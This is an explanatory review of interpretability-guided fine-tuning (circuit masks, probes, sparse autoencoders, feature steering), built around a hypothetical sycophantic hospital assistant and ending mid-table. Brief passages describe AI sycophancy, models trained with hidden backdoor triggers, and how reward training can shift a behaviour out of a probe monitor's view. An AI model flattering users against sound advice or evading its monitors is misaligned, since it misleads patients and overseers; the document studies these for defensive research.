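# Does interpretability-guided fine-tuning improve performance and transparency together, or trade one for the other?

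## What interpretability-guided fine-tuning is and how to measure its two results

Interpretability-guided fine-tuning is a family of methods in which developers study what happens inside a neural network and use what they find to decide how to train it further. The network is usually a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In ordinary training, developers supply examples or a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs improve. Developers don't need to know which internal changes caused the improvement.

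Interpretability is the effort to understand what networks learn and why they behave as they do. Much of the work in the field has only observed models. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability should now help to build better models, because progress through larger models, more data and more computing power is running into bottlenecks. If developers understand a change before they make it, the model might become both more capable and easier to understand. But fine-tuning might also make a model harder to understand, because researchers build their interpretability tools for one particular set of weights, and fine-tuning changes those weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, another broad survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that assurances about a model become less reliable as its weights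 change, and that the mechanism behind a behaviour can change while the measured behaviour stays the same.

### A model, its parts and the tools for reading them

Barez and colleagues describe a medical chat assistant that recommends going to hospital when a patient writes that they passed out at home for a few seconds. When the patient objects that it is probably just stress, the assistant agrees. Researchers call this sycophancy, where a model abandons a sound assessment to agree with the user. Suppose a hospital runs such an assistant and wants to train it to stop doing this.

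Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, by examples or by reward, to change how it behaves. The hospital might collect a few thousand conversations in which a doctor kept giving good advice and train the assistant to reproduce the doctor's replies, or it might let the assistant write its own replies and reward the good ones. Either way, training changes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a very common variant that takes less computing power. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The model multiplies by W + BA instead of the original weight matrix W, and training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as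 many.

A model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, change with each input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the activations at each token form a long list of numbers, and each layer adds a contribution to the list it receives from the layer before. Because the result is a sum, researchers can examine what each part of the model contributed.

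A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that corresponds to a concept. If the activations are a vector h and a direction φ represents "the user wants reassurance", then φ·h measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h should make the assistant more soothing. Barez and colleagues call a pattern a feature only if it predicts the concept and changing it changes the corresponding behaviour. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The idea that concepts lie along straight directions is only a hypothesis, which holds up well for some concepts and fails for others.

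A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept, chosen in advance, from a model's activations. The hospital labels a thousand old conversations by whether the assistant caved in, runs each through the model, and records the activations h while the model processes the assistant's last reply. It then fits weights w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is high when the assistant caved in. The probe takes very little compute to run, so the hospital can leave it on as a monitor, a tool that checks a model's activations or outputs for unwanted behaviour, and have a nurse look at any conversation with a high score.

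A probe finds only what its makers thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels to begin with. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. An encoder turns h into a much longer list z, a decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h, and training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor, the second grows when many entries are active, and λ sets the balance between them. Some later variants instead cap the number of active entries. A person or another language model then labels an entry based on the texts that activate it most strongly, with a label such as "speaker plays down a symptom". As Zhang and colleagues note, researchers train an SAE as a separate module on a frozen model. Fine-tuning then changes the model but not the SAE.

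A circuit is the subset of a model's components that an analysis finds responsible for a behaviour. In the assistant, it might be a dozen attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another, that together make it back down when a patient objects. Researchers test whether a circuit is responsible using ablation, which means removing a component or direction from the computation, usually by replacing it with zero or an average value, to see or control what depends on it. If the assistant stops backing down when researchers ablate those heads, the circuit is necessary for the behaviour. It is sufficient if the assistant still backs down when they ablate everything else.

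### How far to trust the tools

Training based on a faulty reading of a model will be faulty too, so the current quality of the tools matters. Barez and colleagues report that in a badly tuned SAE, features that never or hardly ever activate can make up 10 to 50% of the dictionary. Other features duplicate one another. A general feature can also fail to activate because a more specific one has absorbed part of its direction. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. In the hospital's case, the feature for "speaker plays down a symptom" might miss the patients who blame stress if the dictionary happens to contain a feature for blaming stress. A bigger problem for steering training by these features is that two SAEs fitted to the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half of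 them. Frequent, clear features tend to appear in both, but rare ones vary.

Probes can also mislead because a high score shows that someone can decode a concept from the activations, not that the model uses it. The hospital's probe might respond mostly to the patient's objection, which comes before every retreat, and hardly at all to the retreat itself. One safeguard is to fit a second probe to random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real one. If the difference is small, the probe's own capacity may explain its success. Another safeguard is to remove the probe's direction from the activations, replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and see whether the assistant behaves differently. A change is evidence that the model used the information. If nothing changes, the model may still have used it, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

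The same survey estimates that a circuit typically accounts for only 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and other pathways can take over when researchers disable the main one. Correctly identifying where a model computes something also doesn't guarantee that intervening there will control the behaviour. Overall, the survey concludes that many studies rely on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer.

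### Where interpretability can enter training

A developer can use such readings to shape a training run in at least six places, and the hospital could do so in any of them.

The hospital could choose which weights to update. If the circuit analysis points to twelve attention heads, it could train those and freeze the rest, or attach LoRA matrices only to those heads.

Interpretability could guide the choice of training data. Barez and colleagues describe work on persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for character traits such as sycophancy. Researchers can project training examples onto the vector before fine-tuning and flag those that would induce the trait. The hospital would drop the doctors' replies flagged as giving in, including those a human reviewer would have let through.

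A more ambitious idea is to make the whole update through labelled features. The hospital would let training change the model only by strengthening or weakening features in an SAE dictionary, and could then list which features were strengthened and which were weakened. The list would be useful only to the extent that the labels are accurate.

Blocking a concept means intervening on the activations during training. The hospital might ablate the "user wants reassurance" direction throughout, so that the new behaviour cannot come to depend on it. The persona-vector work instead adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning, which limits how far the model acquires the trait. This is probably because the added direction already shifts the activations toward the trait, so the training examples give the weights less reason to change to produce that shift.

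The hospital can also make the reading part of the reward. With a probe p, the reward might be r − βp(h), where r is the quality of the advice and β sets how much a reading of sycophancy lowers the reward. Finally, the hospital could train the assistant's explanations by requiring it to state why it recommends the hospital and rewarding it when experiments on the model confirm the stated reason.

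These choices differ in how much training can undermine the interpretability tool. A circuit analysis used to select weights is finished before training begins, and the training objective doesn't depend on what the analysis would find afterwards. A probe in the reward is more vulnerable, because training favours any change that lowers the probe's score, whether the change removes the sycophancy or only shifts it to where w no longer detects it. Barez and colleagues list this kind of evasion among the unsolved problems of monitoring. They also note that nobody has yet published a system that, at scale, monitors a model's internals during training, intervenes when a reading leaves its permitted range and then checks the result. Researchers have demonstrated these steps separately.

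### What counts as performance and what counts as transparency

Whether the two goals go together depends on what each word means, and people who disagree about it often have different meanings in mind.

Performance can mean accuracy on the trained task, which here is the share of patients who get the right advice in conversations like those the hospital trained on. It can also mean how well the model handles unfamiliar inputs, such as messages from patients who write in slang or Welsh, or who object for a reason absent from the training examples. Or it can mean keeping other abilities, such as working out a dose or refusing a dangerous request. A model can easily improve on the first measure and get worse on the others. For example, an assistant trained hard not to give in when patients object may stick to its advice when a patient is simply anxious, as the hospital wanted, but also when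 a patient mentions a new fact that should change the advice.

Transparency can also mean several things. In one sense, it means that people know what training changed. Restricting the update to twelve heads helps only partly, because the hospital then knows where the weights changed but not what the heads now compute. Untrained components will also behave differently when their inputs change. A test that Barez and colleagues suggest for explanations in general fits this sense well. People predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with and without the explanation, and the result is the difference in their accuracy.

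Transparency can also mean that monitors still give accurate readings of the model after training. This depends on both the tool and the model, and it can fail however much people know about the update. The hospital may have a perfect record of which heads it trained and still be running a probe that no longer works.

The remaining sense concerns explanations of single outputs. A faithful explanation names what caused the output, whether or not it sounds plausible. If the assistant says it recommended the hospital because fainting can signal a heart problem, but it was reacting to the word "passed", its explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Training on doctors' explanations could make the assistant's explanations sound much more plausible without making them more faithful.

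A claim that a method improves performance and transparency together can therefore mean nine different things, even ignoring the size of the improvement. The published cases differ in which of these they measured.

### Two checks for a claim of joint improvement

Almost any competent fine-tuning improves the trained task, so a better score after guided fine-tuning does not show that the guidance helped. To test that, developers need a matched random control, which repeats the training run with the same budget but replaces the components that interpretability selected with randomly chosen ones. Suppose the assistant gives the right advice in 70% of test conversations before training, 82% after training the circuit's twelve heads, and 81% after training twelve heads drawn at random from the same layers. Only one point of the 12-point gain can be attributed to the circuit analysis, and a few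 more random draws might show that this point is within the noise.

Other uses of interpretability need similar controls. For data selection, the control is an equal number of randomly drawn examples; for a blocked concept, it is a random direction of the same length; and for a probe in the reward, it could be a probe fitted to shuffled labels. Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with random components of matched size whenever researchers test whether a circuit is necessary or sufficient, and they list missing baselines as one of the field's persistent weaknesses. The comparison should also cover unfamiliar inputs and other abilities, because a small, well-chosen update might match a random one on the trained task but do less damage elsewhere.

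To check transparency, researchers can test the reading tools before and after training. They commonly score a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A probe that guesses at random gets 0.5, and one that ranks every positive case above every negative case gets 1. Barez and colleagues cite linear probes that scored above 0.99 on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared.

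In a hypothetical example, the hospital's probe distinguishes replies that cave in from replies that hold firm with an AUROC of 0.95 before training. The hospital fine-tunes the assistant, runs the same labelled conversations through the new model and applies the frozen probe, which is the old probe without any updates. The AUROC falls to 0.70. The hospital then fits a fresh probe on the fine-tuned model's activations and tests it on conversations held back from the fitting, where it scores 0.94. The information has moved but is still readable, so the frozen probe's lower score does not mean that training destroyed the information or that the model learned to conceal it.

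Training could cause this by rotating the direction along which the two kinds of reply differ. Suppose that it did nothing else, that the scores for both kinds follow bell curves of equal width, and that the noise is the same in every direction. An AUROC of 0.94 then corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 standard deviations between the two averages, and an AUROC of 0.70 to a gap of about 0.74. The old probe recovers the full gap multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions, so the cosine is about 0.34 and the angle about 70 degrees. Real activations are messier than this, but Barez and colleagues report that the directions for some features can rotate during fine-tuning, and that dictionary methods such as SAEs cannot currently tell a rotated feature from a new one.

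The result would still be a problem for the nurse who relies on the old probe, because that probe would misrank three pairs in ten until the hospital noticed the drop and refitted it. Refitting requires new activations and trustworthy labels, and such labels are easy to get for rudeness but hard to get for something like deception. If the fresh probe had also scored 0.70, the finding would be more serious, because either the information would be gone or the model would hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A more complex probe could look for the information, but it might construct the answer from incidental patterns.

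The test must use the same conversations before and after fine-tuning, because successful fine-tuning leaves few new examples of caving in, and the monitor can't be graded without them. The hospital should also label a sample of the new assistant's replies, since the old transcripts may not contain the subtler form the habit now takes. AUROC measures only ranking. If training lowers every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays at 0.95, but an alarm with a fixed threshold may never go off, so the results should also include the hit rate at the old threshold.

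Other tools need different tests. For an SAE, researchers can replace the fine-tuned model's activations with the old SAE's reconstructions and measure how much of its performance the model keeps. They can also check whether each entry's old label still fits the texts that activate it. For explanations, they can intervene on the stated cause in both the original and fine-tuned models and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

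Ordinary fine-tuning also rotates features, so the before-and-after test needs a comparison model that received the same training without the guidance. If the frozen probe falls to 0.70 on that model too, the drop comes from fine-tuning in general, and the guidance did not add to it.

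## Updating only the parts of a model that perform the task

The most direct way to guide fine-tuning with interpretability is to find the circuit for a task and train only that circuit. Supporters expect this to improve performance, because it concentrates training on the components that perform the task. They also expect it to make the model easier to understand. Researchers have reported gains in accuracy or speed in several experiments, but in some of them training randomly chosen components worked almost as well. Researchers have done much less to test whether the model becomes easier to understand.

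### From attribution scores to a gradient mask

Suppose the hospital wants to find the components that make its assistant back down. It writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the trigger. In the clean prompt the patient objects that it is probably just stress, and in the corrupted prompt the patient accepts the advice. The two prompts need the same number of tokens because the method compares activations position by position. The hospital also needs a number F that measures the behaviour, such as the model's score for "rest" as the next word minus its score for "hospital". Say F is 3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one.

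The slow way to test a component is activation patching. The hospital runs the clean prompt but gives one component the activation it had on the corrupted prompt, and sees how far F moves. This takes a separate run for every component, and Llama-3.2-3B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 672 attention heads alone. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

score(c) ≈ (a_c(corrupted) − a_c(clean)) · ∂F/∂a_c

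The first factor is the change in component c's activation between the two prompts, and the second is how strongly F responds to a change in that activation. If a head's output changes by (2, −1) and the gradient is (−0.4, 0.2), the score is −0.8 − 0.2 = −1. F should fall from 3 to about 2 if this head alone behaved as though the patient had agreed.

The estimate assumes that F responds linearly. If the response is flat at one end, an important component can get a score near zero. To reduce this error, a common variant called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. It can also score edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another.

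The hospital then ranks the components by the size of their scores, keeps the top few per cent, and ablates everything else to check that the selection works alone. The usual measure is

(F_circuit − F_corrupted) / (F_clean − F_corrupted)

so if F is still 2 with only the circuit running, the circuit recovers 4/5, or 80%, of the behaviour. The answer depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested one circuit in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, in two ways. It recovered 100% of the behaviour when they shifted the other components towards their corrupted activations and 24% when they set them to zero.

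Once it has a circuit, the hospital can train as usual up to the point where the algorithm has a gradient g for every weight. It then updates the weights θ by

θ ← θ − η(m ⊙ g)

where η is the step size and m is the mask, which holds a 1 for each weight in the circuit and a 0 for every other weight. The symbol ⊙ means that each gradient is multiplied by its own entry in the mask. Frozen weights still take part in every calculation, so a small mask does not necessarily make training cheap. Kialy and Ben-Artzi (2026), in *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, timed one masking method that updates only 0.3% of a model's weights. Each pass through the data took as long as in full fine-tuning, because the method calculates all the gradients before discarding most of them.

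### Gains in accuracy, retention and speed

Circuit guidance has had one of its clearest successes in arithmetic. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that their models initially did poorly on, such as adding and subtracting numbers up to 300. Their method, CircuitLoRA, gives some layers more LoRA capacity than others instead of using a gradient mask. They first fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way, found its circuit before and after fine-tuning, and added up how much the edges in each layer had changed. In a new run, they gave the five layers with the most change LoRA matrices of rank 32 (32 columns in B and 32 rows in A) and the other layers rank 8.

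CircuitLoRA raised accuracy on addition and subtraction from 18.30% to 82.70%, averaged over five random seeds. A version that used five random layers instead of the selected ones, with the same number of trainable weights, reached 77.50%. Ordinary LoRA with slightly more trainable weights reached 78.40%, and full fine-tuning reached 79.20%. On the other four tasks, CircuitLoRA's lead over the random-layer version ranged from 0.5 points (multiplication and division) to 10.5 points (continuing number sequences).

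This is a proper matched random control, but the method requires a developer to complete an ordinary fine-tuning run to learn which layers should get more capacity in the next one. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this extra run for two-step sums such as (61 − 45) × 45. Choosing layers from the pooled circuits of the two simpler operations gave 65.50% accuracy, compared with 67.20% using the circuit for the two-step task itself and 62.30% with random layers.

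Wang and colleagues used the same held-out fifth of the data to find circuits and to measure accuracy, so test examples influenced the choice of layers. In their main model, Pythia-1.4B, the choice of five layers out of 24 can carry very little information about individual answers. This possible leak therefore probably does not explain a gain of five points, but using separate data would have ruled it out.

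Researchers hope that a narrow update can teach a model a language with little labelled text without damaging what the model already does. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) identified the attention heads that Llama models used to classify the sentiment of Indonesian sentences. They then trained only those heads and the small normalisation layers, using 25 to 100 examples in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau.

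Natural sentences rarely have an obvious corrupted counterpart, so Nur'aini and colleagues instead scored heads by measuring how far each head's activation departed from its average over a balanced set of examples, and then how far that departure pushed the output towards the correct label. The resulting circuits contained about 63 of the 512 heads in the 1-billion-parameter model and 53 of the 672 heads in the 3-billion-parameter model. Training updated 2.355% of the smaller model's parameters and 2.410% of the larger model's.

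Circuit training raised the smaller model's average accuracy in the four new languages from 49.8% to 54.4%. Full fine-tuning raised it to 55.3%, but accuracy at recognising emotions fell from 41.3% to 6.1%, and accuracy at recognising topics fell from 51.3% to 12.2%. After circuit training, accuracy was 40.2% for emotions and 69.3% for topics. Some of this difference may come from the training settings, because full fine-tuning used the same learning rate as the masked runs and Nur'aini and colleagues did not tune each method separately.

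The circuit compares much less favorably with the random control. Training an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit brought the smaller model to 53.6% in the new languages, only 0.8 points below training the circuit. The larger model reached 58.70% with the random heads and 58.68% with the circuit. Training the circuit did preserve emotion recognition better in both models, by 3 to 4 points. On topics, it was 5 points better than training the random heads in the smaller model and almost 2 points worse in the larger one.

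Kialy and Ben-Artzi looked for a gain in speed instead. Their method, Circuit Fine-Tuning, adapts models that classify images. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP block, which processes each position separately, and the main model they tested has 156 of these components. To score the components before any training, they attach a temporary random readout and run 32 images through the model, each paired with a copy whose patches they have shuffled. This takes about five seconds. They then select the best head in each layer and add the components that score highest for their size, up to a set limit of between 8% and 19% of the parameters.

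They tested the method on VTAB-1k, a set of 19 image classification tasks with 1,000 training images each. It did not improve final accuracy, reaching at most 73.6% compared with 73.7% for the strongest of six baselines, but it needed less training compute. To reach average accuracies of 70, 71, 72 and 73%, the most efficient baseline needed 2.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 3.6 times as much compute as the method, respectively.

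Those multiples come from one run per task, and the baselines followed schedules written for much longer training. Kialy and Ben-Artzi retuned the baselines for short schedules on six of the tasks. Circuit Fine-Tuning still beat every baseline, but its lead over the best one was only 0.7 to 1.0 points, compared with 1.0 to 4.0 points across all 19 tasks with the original schedules. They compared it with random selection only on part of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, where it scored 90.4% against 79.8% for random selection. The evidence would be more convincing if they had repeated this control across the 19 tasks.

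### When a random mask does as well

Seth and colleagues tested more directly whether the choice of components matters. They used CircuitKIT, which they had built as a software library with a shared interface for 13 circuit-finding methods, to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each run made three passes over 500 training examples and updated only 30% of the weights. The control used the same setup but selected the 30% at random.

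The best circuit method, IBCircuit, reached 69.7% on 300 test questions, compared with 66.7% for its random control. EAP-IG reached 67.0%, compared with 66.3% for its control, and EAP, the simpler version without averaged gradients, reached 65.3%, compared with 65.7%. With 300 questions, an accuracy near 67% has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so none of these differences is strong evidence on its own. Across 16 pairs of selection method and model from a wider audit, the mean difference was 0.1 percentage points in favour of random selection.

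They also checked for damage to general language ability by measuring perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Over N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

The model's perplexity (lower is better) rose from 11.05 before fine-tuning to between 12.0 and 14.1 after training with circuit masks, between 11.7 and 13.9 after training with random masks, and between 14.2 and 22.0 after full fine-tuning. A model that always divided its probability evenly among 11 tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 11.

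Seth and colleagues conclude that freezing 70% of the model protected it, regardless of which 70% was frozen. Frozen weights cannot change, and a model's general command of English presumably depends on weights throughout the network. If changing any weight did equal harm and the harms added up, updating 30% of the weights would cause 30% of the harm of full fine-tuning. In the six runs with circuit or random masks, the harm, measured by the rise in log perplexity, was 13 to 37% of that in the matching full runs, with an average of 29%. This arithmetic is rough and covers only six runs, but it fits their explanation well.

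The explanation holds for masks trained with the same recipe but not for every kind of fine-tuning. After adapting a model to three new tasks, Kialy and Ben-Artzi measured how much accuracy it had lost on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark. The model lost 3.3 points with Circuit Fine-Tuning and 5.6 points with LoRA, which trains far fewer weights. It lost 45.6 points with a method that trains small prompts inserted into the model, even though this method trains only 0.1% as many parameters as the model contains. Training a small number of parameters can evidently cause a large loss of accuracy if they are in the wrong kind of place.

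Perplexity can also stay almost the same when a model loses a particular ability. In the experiments by Nur'aini and colleagues, the smaller Llama model had nearly identical perplexity on Indonesian Wikipedia after LoRA (14.08) and circuit training (14.10), but its accuracy at recognising topics was 48.5% after LoRA and 69.3% after circuit training. The CircuitKIT result therefore doesn't rule out that a circuit mask could protect some specific skill better than a random mask of the same size.

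The null result also warrants caution because Seth and colleagues used a single random seed for each fine-tuning run. Their detailed figures come from one combination of model and task, though they report a similar pattern on a second model and a second task. Accuracy in the three full fine-tuning runs ranged from 66.3 to 68.3%, a difference that masks can't explain because these runs didn't use any. Variation of that size could easily hide an advantage of a point or two for circuits.

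BoolQ may also have been an easy test of learning. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. The same model scored 75.5% without training on the task in the paper's pruning experiment, which used a different evaluation procedure. Much of the improvement after fine-tuning may therefore have come from learning the expected answer format, which almost any large group of weights could probably learn.

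### Why the experiments disagree

IBCircuit's circuit scores identified components the model needed, even though the method gave no dependable advantage in deciding which ones to train. Seth and colleagues also used the scores for pruning, which permanently removes components. When they removed the 30% that IBCircuit scored lowest, the model kept 98.6% of its accuracy on BoolQ, compared with 51.9% when they removed a random 30%.

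Nur'aini and colleagues found the same split. Ablating the circuit heads in the larger model cut its accuracy on Indonesian sentiment by 54%, compared with 4% for random heads. But the random heads learned the new languages as well as the circuit heads did. Nur'aini and colleagues call this recruitment, because training gives the task to heads that had little to do with it before. Recruitment is a serious problem for the reasoning behind circuit masks, since a component can be essential to the current behaviour without being the best place to add a new one.

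Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, argue that the usual procedure is flawed because it analyzes the model before fine-tuning. If a task is new, the untuned model has no mechanism for it, so the analysis cannot find the components that will matter later. A mask based on the analysis may then freeze the weights that must change for the model to learn the task.

Their remedy is to predict the later mechanism. They train a copy of the model on 1% of the data, for one pass and at 1% of the normal learning rate. This gives a small change Δθ in the weights, which shows the direction in which training will go. They then calculate how each neuron's attribution score changes as the weights move, and extend that change to K times the distance:

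E_after ≈ E_before + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

Here E is a neuron's attribution score and S is the gradient of that score with respect to the weights. Averaging S at the start and at the projected end allows for some change in the gradient between them. Nobody knows in advance how far training will go, so the method averages the result over ten values of K.

A test of this method on Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, trained only the top 20% of neurons. On arithmetic, accuracy was 43.8% with random selection, 55.8% with selection based on the untuned model, 87.2% with selection based on the slightly trained copy, and 98.8% with selection based on the full prediction. On a logic task, selection based on the untuned model did no better than random selection (87.5% versus 88.3%), but selection based on the full prediction reached 98.5%.

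These numbers need some care because full fine-tuning reached only 15.7% on arithmetic in the same comparison, which suggests that the shared training recipe suited it badly. The best range for K also depends on the task, so developers have one more setting to tune. Still, the large improvement from a tiny trial run is good evidence that the timing of the analysis matters.

The comparisons with random selection look like this side by side:

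| Study | Task | Model that guided the selection | Guided (%) | Random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Addition and subtraction up to 300 | Before and after a first training run | 82.7 | 77.5 |
| Nur'aini and colleagues | Sentiment in new languages, 1B model | Untuned | 54.4 | 53.6 |
| Nur'aini and colleagues | Sentiment in new languages, 3B model | Untuned | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| Kialy and Ben-Artzi | Part of CIFAR-100 | Untuned, with a random readout | 90.4 | 79.8 |
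| Seth and colleagues | BoolQ, EAP-IG mask | Untuned | 67.0 | 66.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Arithmetic | Untuned | 55.8 | 43.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Arithmetic | Predicted | 98.8 | 43.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Logic | Untuned | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Logic | Predicted | 98.5 | 88.3 |

Guidance seems to help most when the model must learn a computation it does badly, and when the analysis accounts for how the model will change. Arithmetic fits this pattern. So do BoolQ and the sentiment tasks, where the models already had a relevant ability and tuning almost any reasonable set of weights could adapt it. The image result fits less well, because the guidance came from an untuned model and still gave a large advantage. Image models may differ from language models here, or the advantage may shrink on other datasets.

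The size of the mask is a less likely explanation. In the CircuitKIT study, a random 30% mask will contain about 30% of the circuit by chance, which makes any benefit of selecting the circuit harder to detect. But Nur'aini and colleagues trained only about 2.4% of the parameters and excluded the circuit heads from their random control, and they also found almost no difference in accuracy on the new languages.

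### Does knowing where training acted make the model clearer?

A circuit mask specifies exactly which weights fine-tuning could change, but so does a random mask. The circuit mask is more transparent only to the extent that researchers know what the selected components do, and that knowledge is less certain than the word "circuit" suggests.

One problem is that the components may not be specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits from five language models for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each task, they measured how much accuracy fell when they ablated that task's circuit, then subtracted the average fall from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. A large difference would mean that the circuit was specific to its task.

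For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing the circuit for another task did almost as much damage as removing the right one, with a gap of 0.7 percentage points under EAP-IG. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks, and at least one of the three shared heads mainly attended to the marker at the start of the text. The model seems to need these components for nearly everything. If the hospital trained such components to stop the assistant from backing down, it could not conclude that it had changed only how the assistant handles objections.

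Smaller units are more specific but less stable. With individual neurons, the gap rose to 29.4 points, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit. The hospital might find that the neurons that matter when a patient with chest pain objects are mostly different from those that matter when the patient has fainted. Li and Subramani saw a similar pattern in a preliminary test with SAE features.

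Addition was the exception among the larger components. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit cut the model's accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Circuit-guided training also produced some of its clearest gains on arithmetic. The two findings come from different models and may be unrelated, but one would expect targeted training to work best on a task that has its own components.

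Another problem is that a circuit depends on the method that found it. For the same task and model, EAP-IG and a second attribution method shared only 23% of the components that either of them selected. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56%. In GPT-2, an old and well-studied language model, Seth and colleagues found that one method produced a circuit that recovered at least 89% of a behaviour in both of their tests. Yet the circuit's 15 highest-ranked components included none of the heads that earlier researchers had identified as responsible.

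Circuit Fine-Tuning shows that this can matter for transparency even when it doesn't hurt performance. When Kialy and Ben-Artzi drew a new random readout, the selected set overlapped with the old one by only 26 to 38%, compared with 10 to 16% expected by chance. Averaging the scores from as many as ten readouts barely changed accuracy on the CIFAR-100 subset. Many different selections evidently work about equally well, so the success of one is poor evidence that it has located the mechanism. Kialy and Ben-Artzi acknowledge this and don't claim that their circuits are unique or causal explanations.

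Even an accurate circuit describes only the model as it was before training. Chen and colleagues report that, for new tasks, the neurons identified at the start can differ drastically from those that govern the finished model. A list of components can also miss changes in how they connect. Wang and colleagues found that, during training, the edges in their models changed two to three times as fast as the components they connected. A head can stay in the circuit while receiving different information or passing its output to different places.

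To understand the trained assistant, the hospital would need to repeat the circuit analysis after fine-tuning and then test the heads' new roles. Repeating the analysis looks feasible, since Wang and colleagues found circuits that reproduced more than 77% of their model's performance at every stage they examined. But this shows only that the selected parts are sufficient for that performance. These studies did not test whether having the circuit helps someone predict the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

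## Fine-tuning through sparse autoencoder features and removable subnetworks

A circuit mask shows which weights training could change, but not what the changes mean. Other methods restrict the change so that people can inspect it. Some leave the model's weights fixed and act only through labelled SAE features, so developers get a list of the concepts that training strengthened or weakened. Another compresses the change into a small subnetwork that developers can switch off. Researchers have learned something about what preference training rewards from the feature lists, but the method they learned most from also badly damaged the models' writing and arithmetic.

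### Training an adapter instead of the model

The hospital could leave its assistant unchanged and train a second, smaller network to adjust the assistant's features while it writes. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, call this Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning, or FSRL. They tested it on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Google's Gemma-2, using public SAEs whose features already had labels.

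FSRL intervenes at a single layer, layer 12 in both models. For each token, the SAE's encoder turns the activation x into a list of feature strengths f. The small network, called the adapter, reads the same x and computes one number for every feature:

z = W_a x + b_a

v_i = sign(z_i) · max(|z_i| − τ_i, 0)

A positive v_i strengthens feature i and a negative one weakens it. The threshold τ_i turns small values into zero, so the adapter leaves most features alone. FSRL then adds v to f, sets any negative result to zero, and uses the SAE's decoder D to translate the difference back into the model's activations:

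x_new = x + D(max(f + v, 0)) − D(f)

Suppose the feature "speaker plays down a symptom" has strength 1, "bulleted list" has strength 2, and both thresholds are 0.2. If z is −1.7 for the first feature and 3.2 for the second, v is −1.5 and 3. The strength of "speaker plays down a symptom" drops to 0, because it can't become negative, and the strength of "bulleted list" rises to 5. The activation therefore moves by −1 times the first feature's direction and +3 times the second's. If the hospital logs those two numbers, it has a complete record of what the adapter changed at that token.

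Training changes only W_a, b_a and the thresholds. Ferrao and colleagues used SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Despite the "reinforcement learning" in FSRL's name, the adapter learned from these fixed pairs and received no reward for answers the model wrote itself. With their settings, the loss for one pair is

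−log σ(10(a_w − a_l) − 5)

where a_w and a_l are the average log probabilities per token that the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If the averages are −0.9 and −1.1, the loss is about 3.05. If training widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. An extra term penalises the total size of v, which keeps the list of steered features short.

Ferrao and colleagues show that, for any one input, steering k features has the same effect on a later linear layer as a LoRA-style update of rank k or less. The adapter can also choose different features for every token, which makes it much more effective than adding the same fixed direction at every token. In the smaller model, the fixed direction lowered the loss from 6.99 to 5.39 at best, while the adapter lowered it to 2.58.

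### Preference training against other abilities

Ferrao and colleagues compared FSRL with ordinary SimPO, which updates all the model's weights. They also ran the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school maths word problems).

| Model | Training | Preference loss | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
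|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | None | 6.99 | 30.1 | 55.8 | 53.5 |
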